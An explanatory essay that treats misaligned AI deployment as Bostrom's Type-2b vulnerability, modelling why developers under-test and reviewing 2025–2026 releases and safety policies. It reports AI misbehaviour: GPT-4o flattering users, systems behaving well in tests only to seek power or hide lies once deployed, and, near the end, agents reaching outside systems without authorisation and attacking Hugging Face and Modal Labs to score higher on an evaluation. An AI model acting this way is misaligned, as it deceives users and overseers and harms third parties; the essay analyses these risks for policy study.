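# Misaligned AI deployment as a Type-2b vulnerability: many small risks, one catastrophe, and the comparison with climate change

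## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its diffuse-incentive type

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that at some level of technology, civilization will almost certainly be devastated unless governance has by then become far stronger than it is today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) and classified the ways technology could cause this devastation. In what he calls a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons, and the damage adds up to a disaster that none of them intended or could have caused alone. His example is a hypothetical form of global warming worse than the real one. Some writers on AI have since compared AI companies to fossil fuel producers.

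Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls but so far no black one. He attributes this to luck, since nobody has been especially careful and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons show how much may have depended on luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both hard to make, but the physicist Leo Szilard could not have known that when he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any capable science student could eventually have destroyed a city.

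### The default condition and the threshold

According to the hypothesis, devastation follows unless civilization leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", Bostrom's name for the present world order. This condition has three features.

- Preventive policing is limited. States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from carrying out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
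- Global governance is limited. No dependable mechanism exists for solving worldwide coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely for money, power, status or convenience, and a very few (he calls them the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

A Type-2b vulnerability arises mainly from weak global governance and people's everyday motives. It would exist even if no one belonged to the apocalyptic residual.

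Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. He notes that this death toll, as a share of population, would be more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and that world GDP fell by perhaps 15 per cent in the Great Depression. He deliberately sets the threshold below human extinction because he is asking what would justify drastic increases in surveillance or world government, and a catastrophe well short of extinction might be enough to justify them.

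Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is also hard to test. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen observes that it concerns every technology that might ever exist, and that how destructive a technology is depends partly on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a society with fire-retardant materials, firefighters and laws. Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis is roughly the converse, that ruinous capabilities of this kind are extremely unlikely to appear even if governance stays as it is.

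The economist Robin Hanson raised several objections in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing that the damage small groups can do rises over time. He also worried that extreme scenarios are bad guides to policy, and said that people looking for unnoticed benefits of stronger governance should look for unnoticed drawbacks too. The objection about data is strong against the fear of ever more dangerous individuals but weak against Type-2b, which doesn't require any individual to become more dangerous. The worry about extreme scenarios applies to every type.

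### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four types, each with a nickname.

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the few people who want mass destruction make devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): a few powerful actors can each devastate civilization, or risk doing so, and have incentives to act. Two nuclear powers would be in this position if whichever struck first could expect to survive.
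- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have incentives to do slight damage, and the combined effect devastates civilization.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk that even well-coordinated actors would have accepted by mistake, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the planet into another form of matter.

Most of these examples involve certain harm, but one involves only a chance of it. In 1942 the Manhattan Project's scientists considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations indicated that it would not. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance that could be resolved only by ten more years of study. The project's leaders might well have gone ahead, out of fear that Germany would get the bomb first. He classifies that case as Type-2a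 rather than Type-0 because the leaders would have known of the danger and rivalry would have driven them to proceed anyway. The harm is a risk externality, which is a chance of disaster that one party's decision imposes on everyone else.

### Worse global warming

Bostrom cites forecasts of roughly 3 to 4.5 °C of warming by 2100 if nobody takes significant action. He then imagines how natural conditions could have differed so that warming threatened civilization. The climate might have been several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases, so that the same emissions caused 15 or 20 °C of warming. Fossil fuels might have been cheaper and more abundant, and clean energy harder to develop. Greenhouse gases might have built up for a long time with little visible harm before temperatures rose sharply. He adds that we may also need to suppose that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the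 planet, could not have solved the problem.

A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *civilizational vulnerabilities*, distinguishes a world with ordinary incentives to emit but a far more sensitive climate from one with an ordinary climate but far stronger incentives. Total damage is the number of harmful acts multiplied by the average damage of each, so an increase in either can push the total over the threshold for catastrophe. A delay between the acts and their damage need not change the total, but it removes the warning, so people may continue for years because they see no harm.

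Bostrom concedes in a note that a climate so sensitive would probably have prevented complex life, given how much carbon dioxide the atmosphere held in the Cambrian period. He therefore offers a second version based on chlorofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that governments phased out under the Montreal Protocol because they damaged the ozone layer. If industry had found far more uses for these gases, and if their effect on the climate had been large, cumulative and slow to appear, the result would have been much the same. This version is less far-fetched, and it involves a manufactured product with no significant natural history that could have revealed the danger.

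In either version, no single actor can cause the disaster or prevent it. Removing any one driver or power station would leave the temperature in 2100 the same to several decimal places, whereas a nuclear war might never start without the government that launches the first strike. Because warming needs a large share of humanity to take part, the incentives behind it must appeal to normal people, while a Type-1 disaster can happen when one person in a million wants it.

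### What it takes to tempt half the world

Bostrom illustrates the role of motives with a hypothetical private action that almost everyone can take. It saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income but harms others, and civilization collapses if half the world's population takes it. He asks how large X must be for that many people to take it.

F(X) is the share of people who would take the action at a given X. When X is zero, F is close to zero, since few people do harm for no gain. F rises with X, and devastation comes once F(X) reaches one half. The outcome therefore depends on how much the median person would have to gain to take the action. Bostrom guesses that this amount is small, perhaps less than 1 per cent of income.

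Suppose, for illustration, that there are 8 billion people with an average income of $10,000 a year, and that devastation means losing half of world output for ten years, or $400 trillion. Divided among the 4 billion people who took the action, that is $100,000 of damage each, in return for saving $100 in the year they took it. But the damage from each act is spread across everybody, so the person who took it bears only about a thousandth of a cent. This averaging is a simplification. With a sharp threshold at one half, a single act matters only if it tips the balance, and the chance of that among billions of people is minute. A purely self-interested person would therefore take the $100, and would be right to expect that refusing it changes nothing.

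Bostrom infers the 1 per cent figure from how little most people give to global charity, which is weak evidence. He admits that people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good. That seems likely, and it could raise the median price substantially. But a higher price helps only against technologies whose private benefit falls below it. If people became twice as altruistic and the price rose from 1 to 2 per cent of income, this would avert disaster only where the action saves between 1 and 2 per cent of income, and many technologies are worth far more than that to their users.

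### What makes a case Type-2b

Two concepts from economics describe most of a Type-2b vulnerability. A negative externality is a cost of an activity that falls on people other than those who choose it, as when a factory's smoke falls on its neighbours. A commons problem arises when each user gains by drawing on a shared resource, such as a fishery, but all lose when everyone does. Both are common, and most cases are survivable. Bostrom's definition and examples suggest the further conditions that a case must meet to count as Type-2b.

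A Type-2b vulnerability requires many actors, each of them insignificant alone. The second condition is stricter. Ten companies that each cause a tenth of a problem don't meet it, because any one of them could make a visible difference by withdrawing. In a Type-2b case no single actor can, so greater caution by one actor achieves, in his words, "basically nothing".

The motives in a Type-2b vulnerability must be ordinary ones, such as profit, status or convenience. The actors need not be malicious or ignorant. They may fully understand the total effect of their actions and still find that each of them would lose something by holding back, without saving anyone.

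The combined harm must meet the threshold for devastation given above. Overfishing can ruin a coastal economy and still fall far short of that threshold, and Bostrom himself has to change the facts about the climate to get a clear example.

Finally, no existing institution stops the process by default. Ozone depletion involved Type-2b incentives, but the institutions turned out to be adequate. Many producers and users had ordinary commercial reasons to keep making and using chlorofluorocarbons, and the harm was cumulative and global, but governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol and carried it out.

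### Misaligned AI as a candidate

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on AI that companies use internally, focuses on systems whose goals differ from what their developers intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes misalignment as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users or society as a whole.

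The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) collects some simple cases of misalignment in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Designers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. They had specified the wrong objective. Another agent learned to open chests with keys but came to value the keys themselves. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. The objective was sound in this case, but the agent learned a different one.

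Thorstad's point is that neither agent was a danger to anybody. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned by the usual definitions, but catastrophe requires a much stronger kind of misalignment, such as giving far too little weight to the harm of humanity losing control of its future. He finds the arguments for expecting such systems unpersuasive. This is a good objection to anyone who moves straight from "misaligned" to "catastrophic". A Type-2b case, however, does not require that any typical system be catastrophic, and disaster could still come about in two ways. Each new system might carry a small chance of being severely misaligned, so that the danger grows with the number of systems. Or many mildly faulty systems might do real but limited harm, and those harms might make one another worse. The second possibility is close to what Atoosa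 Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), calls accumulative risk, in which failures amplify each other until society cannot recover, as opposed to a single decisive event. It also fits the wording of Type-2b better, since that type describes actors who each do actual damage, whereas under the first possibility most actors would do none.

Misalignment becomes a problem for outsiders at deployment, when an AI system leaves testing and gains influence in the world. Public release is the familiar form of deployment, but a company also deploys a model when it lets the model run the company's research or manage its computers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses "deployment" more narrowly, to mean the integration of AI into critical and widely connected infrastructure such as military command and logistics. A fault would do the most harm in those settings, but a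 system may have considerable influence long before it reaches them.

Some writers already compare AI developers with polluters. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a review of published classifications of AI risk, records the view that profit-seeking developers may, like the fossil fuel industry, cause widespread externalities, including misinformation and injustice. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a study of coordination failures, scores AI development level with climate change on its own severity index if developers discount the risk to human existence, and well above it if they take that risk into account. Nielsen argues that each party has reason to join in building advanced AI even if the collective risk is enormous. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build such systems, the catastrophe strikes the developers along with everyone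 else, whereas a conventional externality, such as a factory's pollution, falls entirely on third parties. Drivers also suffer from the climate change they contribute to, so this difference alone does not exclude AI from the Type-2b class.

The Type-2b reading to be tested is that many developers each deploy AI systems with too little testing because taking a modest risk benefits them, and that these risks together amount to civilizational devastation. Bostrom himself does not read the problem this way, since he places a race to build superintelligence under Type-2a. For the Type-2b reading to be right, the danger would have to remain even if any one developer, including the largest, withdrew.

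## Why a small risk can pay for a single developer

The Type-2b reading assumes that a company can benefit from releasing a model it hasn't tested enough. Carlsmith (2021) examines that decision in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report on capable AI systems that make plans and seek power over people in ways nobody intended. He estimated a chance of about 5 per cent that such systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent. His argument depends on people deploying these systems, and it isn't obvious that they would, since almost nobody wants to be disempowered.

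### Beliefs, benefits and costs

Carlsmith imagines decision-makers who have a system ready and can deploy it, test it further, retrain it or scrap it. He stipulates that the system is in fact misaligned and will seek power once deployed, and asks why anyone would deploy it anyway. He answers that the decision depends on what they believe about the system and what they expect to gain or lose if it is aligned and if it is not.

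Developers may not know that their AI system is misaligned. The accuracy of their beliefs depends on how hard they have looked for misalignment, how good their tests are, how closely the tests resemble real use, and how much experience they have with such failures. The system may also deceive them.

The benefits of deployment include profit, power, prestige, the excitement of discovery, and progress on problems such as disease. Decision-makers may also want to keep up with a competitor or stop someone else from deploying a similar system first. Some of these benefits don't require the system to be aligned. A system can earn a company money for years before misbehaving, and the company may expect any misbehaviour to be rare, small or easy to correct.

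Developers also have reasons to be cautious, since unreliable products lose customers and harmful ones bring lawsuits, regulation and a bad reputation. Decision-makers may fear for themselves and their families, and may care about strangers. But harm to strangers affects the decision only if decision-makers care about it or someone makes the company pay for it.

Carlsmith suggests climate change as a possible analogy. Deploying a risky AI system, like emitting carbon, could make sense for whoever does it and still be bad for society, especially when a great deal of money and power is at stake.

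Carlsmith sees a difference between AI deployment and climate change. Emitters generally suffer little and late from their own emissions, whereas a developer whose system failed on the scale of an escaped engineered virus could be among the victims, perhaps immediately. That ought to make developers far more careful than drivers. He replies that any one deployment may add only a little to the danger, because misbehaviour is unlikely or the possible damage is limited, while the total over many deployments could still be catastrophic. He adds that people have often risked death for power, glory, an ideology or a discovery.

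### How long to test

A simple model shows how much difference the developer's own stake makes. Suppose a company is deciding how many weeks, t, to test a model before release. If it released the model today, the probability of catastrophe would be p₀. Testing removes a constant proportion of the remaining risk each week, at a rate k, so the residual risk after t weeks is p₀·e^(−kt). Each week costs the company c in staff, computing and postponed sales. A catastrophe would cost society L, and the company would bear a share s of that, its private share of harm. The company's expected cost is

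c·t + s·L·p₀·e^(−kt)

The cost of testing rises steadily, while the expected loss from catastrophe falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The company does best to stop when one more week would cost as much as it saves, which happens when c = k·s·L·p₀·e^(−kt). Solving for t gives

t = (1/k)·ln(s·L·p₀·k/c)

If the quantity inside the logarithm is 1 or less, even the first week isn't worth its cost to the company, so the company releases the model at once.

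Society bears the whole loss, so its best testing time comes from setting s to 1. That time is longer than the company's by (1/k)·ln(1/s), which doesn't depend on L, p₀ or c. A worse catastrophe therefore increases both times by the same number of weeks, and the shortfall stays the same as long as the company tests at all and its share of the loss doesn't change.

Suppose L is $10 trillion, s is 1 per cent, p₀ is 1 per cent, k is 0.1 a week and c is $20 million. The company would test for about 16 weeks, but society would want it to test for 62.

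| Who decides | Weeks of testing | Residual risk | Expected loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 62 | 0.002% | $0.2 billion |
| A company without close rivals | 16 | 0.2% | $20 billion |
| A company whose rivals make delay five times as costly | 0 | 1% | $100 billion |

The extra 46 weeks would cost the company about $0.9 billion and remove nearly $20 billion of expected harm. But its own expected loss would fall by only about $0.2 billion, so doing what is best for society would leave the company roughly $0.7 billion worse off.

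Software engineers have long used a rule of the same form. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (Awasthi and Chaudhary, 2009) restates a version by Goel and Okumoto, in which a company weighs the cost of testing time against the extra cost of fixing faults after release. The best release time is (1/b)·ln(ab/C), where a is the expected number of faults, b is the rate at which testing finds each one, and C is the weekly cost of testing divided by the extra cost of fixing a fault in use. If testing time is expensive enough, the best choice under this rule is not to test at all. The rule includes harm to outsiders only if the company pays for it.

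### What the result depends on

The dollar figures and probabilities are illustrative, and nobody knows p₀ or k for a real frontier model. The shortfall depends only on k and s. It would halve to 23 weeks if either testing worked twice as fast or the company bore 10 per cent of the harm instead of 1 per cent.

The shortfall exists because the company receives a larger share of the gain from an early release than of the harm. The example assumes that a week's delay costs society $20 million, the same as it costs the company. This is probably too low, because a useful model also benefits its users. If delay cost society ten times as much as it cost the company, society's best testing time would fall from 62 weeks to 39. If it cost society a hundred times as much, the shortfall would vanish, because the company would bear 1 per cent of both the harm and the cost of waiting. If AI's benefits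 go overwhelmingly to its users, the shortfall is probably smaller than 46 weeks.

Assuming that the company bears a fixed share of the harm is another simplification, and it understates the gap for the worst disasters. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that companies may underweight catastrophic risks if their ability to pay caps what they can lose. In the example, the company's share of the $10 trillion catastrophe is $100 billion. Suppose that this is all the company has. If the harm were instead $400 trillion, the figure used earlier to illustrate devastation, society would want 99 weeks of testing, but the company would still stop at 16 because it would have nothing more to lose.

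The model also assumes that further testing keeps reducing the risk. Carlsmith doubts this, since even a system that behaves well in long tests may meet situations after release that its testers never tried. If tests could never find half of the initial risk, a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe would remain however long the company waited. For a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, that is an expected loss of $50 billion, and society might prefer a different design or no release. Similarly, under Goel and Okumoto's rule, it is better never to use software when its failures in use would cost far more than the software is worth.

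There is evidence that people take less care when others bear the losses. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compares fraud at cash machines in different countries. In the United States, a bank that disputed a customer's complaint had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless, which led to widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but spent it more effectively, and they suffered much less fraud. So a company that bears only a small share of the losses may choose worse tests as well as spend fewer weeks on them.

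### What rivals do to the cost of waiting

When a company with a close rival holds back a model for more tests, it may lose customers as well as time. Bengio and colleagues list this risk of losing market share to less cautious competitors among the market pressures on AI safety.

Suppose rivalry multiplies the company's cost of delay by five, to $100 million a week. The first week of testing reduces the company's own expected loss by only about $100 million, so it gains nothing by testing and releases the model at once. Society's best testing time is still 62 weeks, because the company's lost sales are its rival's gains. In general, if rivalry multiplies the private cost of delay by m, the shortfall is (1/k)·ln(m/s). This formula holds up to the value of m at which the company stops testing, which is five in this example. If m were three, the company would test for about five weeks.

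Sales that a company loses to a rival leave society no worse off only if the rival's model is about as good and as safe. If the rival is more reckless, a careful company that waits may push customers towards a more dangerous product. Carlsmith mentions companies that might deploy systems below their own safety standards because they expect their competitors' systems to be worse. This can be a sound reason for a company to hurry, but every company can give it, including those that are wrong about their rivals.

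This kind of rushing is familiar in software. Anderson calls the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many markets where a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The early leader in such a market attracts other companies' products, and its customers then find it expensive to leave.

Science offers better evidence, because researchers can measure both the rivalry and the quality of the work. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in a public database with objective measures of quality. In the paper's model, a scientist who spends longer on a project improves it but runs a greater risk that someone else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, and in the data, scientists finished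 these projects faster and at lower quality. The effect was weaker among scientists whose jobs made them care less about being first, which suggests that the race caused much of the haste. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. The study supports the direction of the effect, but it doesn't establish whether the multiplier for an AI company is five or one and a half.

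The multiplier could be small. Askell and colleagues point out that companies often do better by entering a market late, when they can learn from the leader's research and know more about customers and regulation. They present their analysis as a pessimistic case, which assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first. They also note that a race need not have an end. Companies that compete indefinitely to stay slightly ahead have the same reason to hurry with every new model.

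### The developer's own danger

Carlsmith's reservation is, in effect, that s, the company's share of the loss, may be much larger than 1 per cent. Suppose the company is worth $1 trillion and the catastrophe would destroy it. Its share of a $10 trillion loss is then 10 per cent, and it tests for 39 weeks, or 23 if rivalry makes delay five times as expensive. This is much better than not testing, but the company still stops well before the 62 weeks that would be best for society, because even if it loses everything it bears only a tenth of the total loss.

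The size of the initial risk also matters. If p₀ is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same $1 trillion company with the same rivals releases its model immediately, while society would still want 39 weeks of testing. Fear of its own ruin restrains a developer much less when the risk is small, and the Type-2b reading is about small risks.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result with a more elaborate model. Two firms that care only about profit choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may occur and end both firms' profits forever. When the hazard is high, the firms do not race forever, and restraint can hold without government intervention. When it is intermediate, either racing or restraint can sustain itself. When it is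 low, both firms race, even though each knows the disaster would ruin it. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a more pessimistic model, in which the shared catastrophe cancels out of each developer's decision about whether to race. If it is certain that one of two developers will build a dangerous system, each may reason that the disaster will strike it no matter which of them is responsible, so only the prize depends on who gets there first. The catastrophe cancels out fully only if one developer's system replaces the other's. If each new system adds its own risk, a developer that holds back makes itself somewhat safer.

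Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two motives. In the paper's model, three labs race through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe would destroy all three labs' stakes, but each lab counts only its own third of that loss. The labs take 18 months to get through this period, but would take 69 under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. All three would do better by slowing down, even if harm to people outside the labs is ignored.

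Ignoring the other labs' losses explains only part of this haste. A lab whose only reasons to hurry were that and ordinary impatience for profits would keep slowing down until another month's delay lowered the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by just 0.0075. At the speed Gan's labs race, another month would lower it by 0.083. The contest for commercial leadership explains the rest. On average, it accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in the probability of catastrophe between racing and the common rule if full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk, and 44 per cent if it carries a 25 per cent risk. These percentages should be treated with caution because Gan assumes how fast the labs race and then sets the strength of the contest to produce that speed, so any other motive for haste would count as part of the contest.

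### Customers, crashes and medicines

Companies have several selfish reasons to make safe products, and Carlsmith takes these seriously. He writes that if nobody could teach a cleaning robot what its owners wanted, we should expect companies to have trouble selling cleaning robots, rather than expect many robots to kill people's cats.

Business customers may pay for safety directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to other firms. The supplier isn't liable for accidents and suffers no direct reputational damage, but its customers bear costs when the AI model is unsafe, so they are willing to pay for additional safety training. This gives the supplier a reason to prevent harm to its customers, but not to people who never bought anything. Askell and colleagues add that customers often won't be able to judge how safe a complex AI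 system is, and can't pay more for safety they don't recognise.

The cat argument also works only for faults that people notice before they buy. Carlsmith asks us to imagine genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines or business strategies in return for food and entertainment. They behave well in the laboratory, but would seize power if that got them more food. In a pandemic or a close election, some people would use the chimpanzees despite the danger because they are so useful, and those who refused would fall behind.

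Carlsmith's example of a costly failure is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes in 2018 and 2019 cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Boeing probably bore a large share of the total harm, which was small enough for one company to pay for. A penalty of that size would do little to prevent a rare catastrophe. In the testing model, a company that expected to lose $20 billion if a catastrophe occurred, and faced an initial risk of 1 per cent, would not test at all, because the first week of testing would reduce its expected loss by about as much as the week cost.

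But ordinary failures are much more likely than catastrophes, and testing for them may reduce the risk of both. This seems to me the best reason to think the model is too pessimistic. Suppose the company also faces a 30 per cent chance of an ordinary failure that would cost it $20 billion, and the same tests reduce both risks at the same rate. If it had no close rivals, it would then test for 36 weeks instead of 16, and the risk of catastrophe would fall to about 0.03 per cent.

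This is reassuring to the extent that ordinary and catastrophic failures come from the same faults, as they often may. But Carlsmith warns that a system that wants to be deployed has a reason to behave well in tests, and that training it not to lie may teach it only to avoid lies that people detect. Companies would then remove the embarrassing faults but leave some of the dangerous ones. Tests for ordinary failures should narrow the gap, perhaps a great deal for simple systems, but they are least reliable for the systems that worry Carlsmith most.

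Pharmaceutical companies gain a lot from reaching the market first, but they have not raced to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, industry standards, liability and market forces already make companies pay for more of their safety failures. In the model, these institutions have raised s or stopped companies from choosing t for themselves. The industry is therefore good evidence that a society can correct the incentives, but poor evidence that competing companies would be careful without such institutions. Askell and colleagues argue that the corresponding pressures on AI companies are weaker.

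Askell and colleagues treat profit-seeking as a worst case, not a realistic assumption, because employees and managers often care how their products affect others. A developer who gives real weight to strangers' interests behaves as if s were higher. Even 10 per cent would halve the shortfall in the original example.

### The most optimistic developer ships first

So far we have assumed that every developer knows the true risk. In practice developers will disagree about it, and the disagreement affects who releases a model first. Suppose that five companies each have a model with a true initial risk of 1 per cent, but believe the risk to be 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 per cent. With the original figures and no rivalry, they test for 0, 9, 16, 23 and 32 weeks respectively. The company that underestimates the risk fivefold releases first, and its untested model carries the full 1 per cent risk, even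 though the median company estimated the risk correctly.

Carlsmith likens this to the "winner's curse". When bidders at an auction are unsure what an object is worth, the one who overestimates its value most tends to win and pay too much. The more companies there are, the more likely that at least one is badly overconfident, has little regard for others or faces unusually weak regulation. An early release by that company can then push the others to hurry.

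Some factors make a developer less likely to take such a risk. Advanced models require money and talent, and Carlsmith notes that the organisations with the most of both may also be among the more responsible ones. A sensible company could also treat its rivals' caution as evidence of danger. If four competent competitors are still testing similar models, they may have noticed a problem. But the company might equally conclude that they are slow, and it has a financial reason to prefer that explanation.

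Clear warnings might bring the companies' estimates closer together, but Carlsmith doubts they would be enough, citing climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet more than thirty years later some people still denied the problem and it was still getting worse.

With five companies, persuading the most optimistic one to withdraw would help a lot, because the next would release its model only after nine weeks, when the true risk had fallen to about 0.4 per cent. With fifty companies spread over the same range of opinion, the next most optimistic would probably release its model only days after the first would have.

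## What developers have done when safety cost them time

If the testing-time model is roughly right, AI companies with close rivals can be expected to release models sooner than society would want. Since 2025, several of these companies have disclosed a good deal about their releases, accidents and delays, and journalists and outside evaluators have added more. The companies chose most of what they disclosed, so the reasons they give warrant more caution than the dates.

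### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy, partly because people tend to reward agreeable answers.

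Before the release, the automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company released the model because of the good test results and user response, despite its testers' vague unease.

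The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even a fault lasting a few days could affect a great many people.

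OpenAI's motive fits the Type-2b reading well, because it released a slightly undertested model for the ordinary reason that users liked it. The case is weaker evidence of haste. OpenAI mentioned no deadline or competitor, and another month of the same tests would probably have found nothing, because none of them measured sycophancy. The company skipped the slower job of finding out what was bothering its testers.

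It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch. Until then it had used its tests for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mostly to track progress. The quick reversal also supports the optimistic view that companies fix faults their customers notice, although this fault was easy to see and undo.

### Testing time and safety documents

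The evidence that test periods have shrunk is more direct. The *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, down from months. One person who tested GPT-4 had six months, and said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers of o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had less than a week.

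OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. If so, some of the reduction in testing time is harmless. But automated tests check only for problems their designers thought to look for, and the GPT-4o update had passed tests of that kind.

Several companies also published their safety documents late or not at all. A developer normally issues a "system card" or "model card" that describes the tests it ran and what it found. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published the card about three weeks later. OpenAI issued no card for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. When a card is missing, customers can't tell whether the company tested poorly or tested carefully and was slow to write up the results, so they can't reward the companies that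 test more.

Anthropic came close to conceding the problem in the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledged new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will get them right. Companies list risks broadly in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these disclosures acknowledge possible failures but aren't evidence that any have occurred.

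### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for when they will hold back a dangerous model, and both sets now take competitors' actions into account. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

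There is a reasonable argument for such a clause when the risk is misuse. A criminal needs only one unguarded model, so if a rival already offers one, strict limits on OpenAI's model protect the public less. The argument is much weaker for misalignment, because a second poorly controlled system adds its own danger.

Anthropic had gone further than OpenAI by pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy is therefore weakest in a close race, when a company has the most reason to hurry.

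In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, graded nine companies. *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (Min, 2026) reported a C+ for Anthropic, a C each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a D+ for Meta, and an F each for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped their "red lines", the levels of risk at which they had said they would stop development. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) quoted the evaluators as saying that the four were "moving the goalposts". The institute worries that this will press other companies to lower their standards too.

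The grades are a rough measure. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts assigned them using public information and what the companies supplied. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so a low grade may partly reflect secrecy. Mistral objected that the method doesn't suit companies like itself, which let users download and modify their models. The finding about red lines is firmer than the grades because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

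### Incidents during testing and training

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks on their own, for example by running programs and using websites. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached outside systems without authorisation while the companies were testing or training them.

The most serious known case came in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and another company, Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the attacks as an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in an essay that September that nobody was physically hurt and the economic damage was minimal.

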